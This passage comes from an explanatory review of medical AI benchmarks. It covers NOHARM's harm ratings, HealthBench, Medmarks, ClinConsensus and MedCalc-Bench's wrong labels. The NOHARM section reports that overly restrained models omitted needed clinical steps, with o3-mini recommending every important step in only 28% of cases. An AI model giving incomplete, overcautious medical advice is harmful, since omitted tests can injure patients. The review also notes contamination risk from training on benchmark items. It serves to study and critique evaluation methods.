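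Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models that are fairly small by current standards, and gave them no solved examples. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a paired score of 0.827 for a language model on MEDEC, the source of the English set above. The two paired measures may not be identical, but the result suggests better systems can do this task reasonably well.

### Severe harm and omissions in NOHARM

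NOHARM, the benchmark on which clinical tools did better than general models, measures harmful advice directly. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. They selected 100, ten from each of ten specialties. Language models proposed good and bad next steps for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a particular blood test.

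Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale, considering the harm of taking an inappropriate step and of leaving out an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three called it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest safety score in the study's first version, advised giving it more slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction.

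The newer of the study's two versions adds ten altered forms of every case, for a total of 1,100 items. It covers 20 language models and four clinical tools, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

| Result | First version, 2025 | Newer version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best to worst system | 8.7% to 22.2% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
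| Same figure for a program that recommends doing nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Share of severe errors that were omissions | 77% | Over 80% |

Most of the danger came from omissions, such as leaving out a test needed to diagnose a disease in time. An answer with such an omission can be the most harmful one even if everything it states is true. MedQA can't detect these omissions because the model only picks one of the listed options.

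The first version measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Safety was highest at moderate levels of restraint. OpenAI's o3-mini had the most restraint, but it recommended every important step in only 28% of cases. GPT-5 became safer when the researchers instructed it to be less restrained.

Wu and colleagues write that doing nothing carried more potential harm than any of the models. It did affect more cases, but the two worst models in the first version made more severe errors, about 40 each compared with 29 for doing nothing, concentrated in fewer cases.

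The rates don't estimate how often patients come to harm, because the researchers picked cases of some clinical significance and a doctor would normally review the advice before acting on it. The grading also penalises short answers for each important step they omit. General models needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to do their best, while the clinical tools did not, which may explain some of the clinical tools' lead.

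Omissions are hard to measure automatically. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), language model judges detected wrong doses and mixed-up patient identifiers much more reliably than missing steps. NOHARM reduces this problem by giving its automatic grader the physicians' list of steps to check.

### Physicians on the same cases

For the first version, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using their usual resources but no AI. The best model's safety score was 9.7 percentage points above the physicians' score, and the weakest model's was 19.2 points below it. Picking the best of 31 models after seeing the results slightly overstates the models' advantage. The physicians were also generalists answering questions that another doctor had thought worth sending to a specialist.

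The newer version includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. Wu and colleagues report less harm with AI assistance. They also calculated how the physicians would have scored if they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans scored higher than GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it, so the physicians contributed useful steps that the model had missed.

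Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* on 20 models tested in a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system. The models made potentially harmful choices 16.6% of the time when responding to prepared clinical instructions. With a brief safety reminder, the rate fell to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The reminder presumably taught the models no medicine, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of these choices. The study did not measure injuries to patients.

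### Whether higher-scoring models do less harm

These distinctions may rarely matter when ranking models by accuracy if models that know more also make fewer dangerous mistakes. The first version of NOHARM gives this some support. Safety had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model with the higher score would also be the safer one in about 71% of pairs for GPQA-Diamond and 72% for LMArena.

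Neither of these tests is medical, although the paper's abstract describes the correlations as being with "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks". MedQA, the only medical test in the comparison, did not correlate significantly with safety. It correlated only with restraint, at 0.51, and more restraint did not reliably make a model safer. No outside test predicted whether a model would recommend all the important steps.

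This doesn't prove that MedQA scores are unrelated to harm, because the comparison covered at most 31 models and saturation leaves the leading ones with nearly equal MedQA scores, which weakens any correlation. A model's age, size and ability to reason at length did not predict its safety either. A hospital that chose between two models by their GPQA-Diamond or LMArena scores would pick the less safe one nearly three times in ten, and MedQA has not been shown to predict safety even that well.

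## Newer medical benchmarks and their own weaknesses

Like NOHARM, other recent benchmarks drop answer options, and several replace exam questions with material from hospitals. These changes fix weaknesses in MedQA and CBLUE, but they often make the scoring harder to trust.

### HealthBench: points for meeting physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. The score for a reply is

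S = points for all criteria the reply meets / sum of the positive points

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever of 38.5 °C. The list might give 10 points for advising urgent medical care, 5 for asking about feeding and alertness, and 3 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting that the parent wait a day. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language but doesn't ask about feeding and alertness scores 13/18 = 72%. One that asks about both in plain language but never mentions urgent care still scores 8/18 = 44%, although the baby could die because of that omission.

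In HealthBench, a language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Warner and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5 mini instead when they included HealthBench in Medmarks, and changing the grader can affect scores considerably. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar criteria for Chinese cases and had both physicians and GPT-5.1 grade the same answers. The answers met 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria according to two groups of physicians, but only 36.9% according to GPT-5.1.

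It is hard to tell how much models can still improve on HealthBench. GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 in the *Nature Medicine* comparison with clinical tools, but Warner and colleagues found HealthBench among the hardest of their open-ended tests. The two studies used different graders and sets of models.

HealthBench also covers a fairly narrow part of medicine. Most of its conversations are with patients, so it doesn't test whether a model can code a diagnosis or extract facts from a record. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) add in *MLB* that the conversations are simulated. The model writes only one reply, so it can earn points for asking a good question without having to use the answer.

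### MedHELM and Medmarks: private records or open data

MedHELM covers much more of a hospital's work. Its developers started from a list of medical tasks that clinicians had checked, then found or built datasets for them, many from real records. This improves content validity, but few outsiders can run the whole test. According to Warner and colleagues, 16 of its 37 benchmarks are fully public, 7 require researchers to obtain credentials, and 14 are private. One advantage of the private records is that model developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

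Medmarks, by contrast, uses only open data. Of its 30 benchmarks, 19 have answers that a program can check. These include MedQA and tests of medical calculation and of finding errors in notes. Language models grade the other 11, which call for free text such as answers to patients' questions. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on the checkable tasks and 12 on the open-ended ones. They ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beat the others.

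| Model | Win rate, checkable tasks | Rank | Win rate, open-ended tasks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.663 | 1 | 0.471 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.640 | 2 | 0.624 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 | 4 | 0.500 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 5 | 0.639 | 1 |
| Baichuan M3 | 0.598 | 8 | 0.568 | 3 |

Gemini's fall from first to eighth suggests that a ranking on questions with fixed answers is a poor guide to which model writes the best free text. But GPT-5 mini was one of the graders on nearly all the open-ended tasks, and it may have favoured the two GPT models. A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. Adding ten weak models would raise the win rates of all the strong ones, even though none had improved.

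Medmarks gives mixed evidence on whether medical training helps. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse than its general counterpart, Qwen3 235B, on the checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly better on the open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Warner and colleagues also cite AntAngelMed, which scored 0.552 against its base model's 0.517. Another table in the paper gives 0.487 and 0.489 for these two models, which would be almost no improvement.

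MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level exam questions, is the hardest of the checkable benchmarks. The models averaged about 24% on it and 78% on MedQA. The newest models in these tests date from around the start of 2026, so the leading ones have probably improved since. Harder questions can separate strong models again, but MedXpertQA is still an exam, and its difficulty isn't evidence that it predicts how a model would do with patients.

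Open data also make contamination more likely. Eight of the Medmarks datasets come with training items, and the software lets developers reward a model for each correct answer as it trains. Warner and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way on three of the datasets. Such training may teach useful skills, but it makes later scores on the same benchmarks harder to interpret. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tasks are single questions and that Medmarks does little to test safety or fairness.

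### Chinese benchmarks after CBLUE

MLB, a 4,250-question benchmark by He and colleagues, combines 100 items from each of three CBLUE extraction tasks (CMeEE, CMeIE and CHIP-CDN) with 17 private datasets based on sources such as hospital records, clinical guidelines and online consultations. About 300 physicians reviewed the material. The best model overall, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 87.8% on understanding records but 61.3% on services for patients, which He and colleagues present as a gap between benchmark skill and clinical use. However, the lower score doesn't show how well Kimi-K2-Instruct talks to patients, because all four patient-service datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, which language models helped to write.

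*LLMEval-Med* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also moved away from textbook sentences and search queries. Its 2,996 questions, most of them open-ended, come from health records and from scenarios that medical experts wrote. The paper contrasts these sources with the public internet, although its appendix also lists public datasets. Medical professionals wrote the reference answers and checklists of what a good response should contain. GPT-4o graded responses from 0 to 5, and those graded 4 or higher counted as usable.

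Ten physicians checked a sample of LLMEval-Med and judged 86% of it factually correct. Zhang, Shen and colleagues treat this as a strength because only 70% of a MedQA sample passed the same check. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the work of Saab and colleagues, whose physicians unanimously rejected only 2.9% of MedQA's answer keys, so the two groups must have applied very different standards. If the 86% figure is right, about one in seven LLMEval-Med items contains a factual error, which could lower the score of a model that answers correctly.

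Human raters and GPT-4o agreed about 92% of the time on whether a response was usable, except when the task was to write a medical text. On those tasks, GPT-4o accepted many responses that the human raters rejected, so the researchers used human ratings instead. DeepSeek-R1, the best of 13 models, gave usable responses to 84% of the knowledge questions and 44% of the writing tasks. Some of this drop may come from the change of grader, because the human raters counted a response as usable only if it scored well on several qualities, including safety and readability.

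*MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 700,000 tasks, including structuring medical records, checking prescriptions and planning treatment. Clinicians from over 500 Chinese institutions helped to refine and review them. The platform keeps the answers on its own servers and draws a new test about every three months. This makes it harder to train on the test, but a model's score could change from one test to the next because the new questions are easier or harder.

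An older language model, Qwen2.5-72B, grades the free-text answers. About 1,000 medical professionals rated a sample of roughly 20% of the benchmark, and their ratings agreed closely with Qwen's, with a kappa above 0.82 on key tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 62.5 out of 100. The tested models averaged only 18.4 on safety and ethics.

That very low figure may partly reflect the 512-token limit Ding and colleagues set on each answer, which could cut off a long answer before it reached a warning. They also report that agents, which are models with added tools, memory and safety checks, averaged 73.4 on "the same tasks". But they describe separate safety datasets for the agents, so the comparison doesn't reliably show how much the added safety checks helped.

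### ClinConsensus: a threshold that many physicians missed

ClinConsensus tries to stop a model from building up a respectable average out of many incomplete answers. Its 2,500 cases cover 36 specialties. Physicians either wrote them from experience or adapted them from real cases, and each case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. An answer that meets *s* of them gets a score of

C = max(0, *s* − 9)/21

An answer that meets nine criteria therefore scores 0, and one that meets 15 scores 29%.

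To set this threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers required at least ten. But the median was nine, which means at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero.

The 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested met 39.6% to 52.1% of the criteria, more than the physicians' 34%. GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers and was stricter than the physicians who graded the human answers, so the models' lead may be larger than it looks. However, most of the physicians were residents, who are still in training, and they may have left out points that seemed obvious to them. The comparison doesn't show that the models would treat these patients better.

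With the threshold, the models' scores fell to between 17.8% and 32.9%. Most of this drop of about 20 points follows from the formula, although Zheng and colleagues present it as a persistent gap in coverage. An answer that meets 15 criteria drops from 50% to 29% even though it is well above the threshold. The scores are also low because the researchers removed cases on which earlier models had met more than half of the criteria, so the models' ample room for improvement on ClinConsensus is partly by design.

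The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and standard disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about a case's medical content. In one case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy probably had inflamed lungs as a side effect, and every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. Each criterion still has equal weight, so missing a dangerous drug interaction lowers the score no more than missing a point about wording.

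Physicians also disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. When one group's decisions were scored against the other's, the average macro-F1 was 0.77. A small Qwen model trained on physicians' decisions did better, averaging 0.83 against the two groups. The answers it graded came from models not included in its training data, but apparently covered the same 250 cases, so it might do worse on new cases.

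The table compares the main designs. Its last column gives the nearest thing each has to evidence of criterion validity.

| Benchmark | Source of cases | Response | Grader | Data | Nearest evidence of criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Simulated conversations | Free text | Language model with physicians' criteria | Open | Physicians wrote the criteria |
| MedHELM | Existing datasets and hospital records | Mixed | Programs and several language models | Partly private | Some tasks use real records |
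| Medmarks | 30 public benchmarks | Mixed | Programs and language models | Open | None |
| LLMEval-Med | Records, expert scenarios and public datasets | Mostly free text | GPT-4o, and people for writing tasks | Open | GPT-4o and people mostly agreed |
| MedBench v4 | Material from hospitals and medical societies | Mixed | Programs and a language model | Answers hidden | Clinicians and the grader mostly agreed |
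| ClinConsensus | Physicians' scenarios and adapted real cases | Free text | Language model with physicians' criteria | 900 easier cases open, the rest on request | Physicians answered some cases and checked the grading |

A grader that agrees with physicians applies the criteria much as they would, but its scores may not predict how a model performs in real care.

### Wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench

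MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from a description of the patient. Scoring doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, because a number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the gold label. But language models helped to produce the labels. GPT-3.5 matched patients with calculations, GPT-4 extracted the values, and a program calculated the results.

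*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports several kinds of error in these labels. In one item, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. In another, the program counted part of a coma score twice. A third item required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

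The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check all 1,047 test labels five times. It flagged 279 of them (26.6%) as likely errors in at least four of the five checks. A physician picked seven of the flagged labels from his own field and agreed that all seven were wrong. This is encouraging, but even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share of correct flags could be as low as 59%.

Gemini then recalculated the answers without seeing the original labels and reached a consistent result for 887 items. Its result differed from the label by more than 5% on 220 of them, and it marked another 66 as impossible to calculate. Together these are 27.3% of the test. This is close to the first estimate, but the same model produced both, so both could contain the same mistakes.

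The best evidence comes from three physicians, who worked out the answers to 50 items on which the old and new labels differed most. Their answers agreed with 10 of the original labels and 37 of the new ones. For most whole-number scores, a difference of one point counted as agreement, although one point can sometimes change a patient's treatment. The result confirms that many of the largest disagreements were errors in the benchmark, but not that all 279 flags were correct, because the 50 items were not a random sample of them.

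The errors also made the benchmark look harder than it was. A solver that gave Gemini's new answer to all 887 items would match the original label on only 601, or 68%. Four leading models from early 2026 scored close to that, at 62.5% to 69.4% against the original labels. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original labels understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because they leave out 160 items on which Gemini's answers were inconsistent.

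Training on wrong labels can also produce a worse model. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones. Training on the original labels raised the model's score on the physicians' 50 items from 28% to 38.4%, while training on the new labels raised it to 51.9%. MedCalc-Bench, whose developers have since released updated versions, is one of the eight datasets that Medmarks offers for training.

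### Common faults in 56 benchmarks

*Beyond the Leaderboard* looked for such weaknesses in 56 medical benchmarks, including MedQA, HealthBench, LLMEval-Med and MedCalc-Bench. It used a checklist of 46 criteria covering design, data, scoring, validation and upkeep, and gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The table shows some of the most common failures.

| Fault | Benchmarks (out of 56) |
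|---|---|
| No test of whether models handle uncertainty | 51 |
| No test with altered or noisy input | 50 |
| No measures against contamination | 49 |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 |
| No clear audit or expert review of the data | 31 |
| No link to formal standards such as ICD | 28 |
| No assessment of the model's reasoning | 27 |

The first two faults matter most for safety, because a benchmark with both can give a high score to a model that is confidently wrong or that fails when someone rewords a question. The lack of a maintenance plan is also serious, because medical guidelines change. Some other criteria don't suit every test. For example, a benchmark of conversations with patients has little need for ICD codes.

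The counts depend partly on how well the developers documented their work, since missing information earned no points. GPT-4o drafted the scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics checked them. The three agreed well on the five benchmarks they all scored, with a kappa of 0.78. For most of the others, a single researcher did the initial check while looking at GPT-4o's draft.

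The checklist covers the accuracy of reference answers, but the researchers judged this from papers, code and websites. They could see whether MedCalc-Bench's developers had described checking their labels, but someone had to go back to the notes and redo the calculation to discover that a patient's haemoglobin value had been mistaken for albumin.
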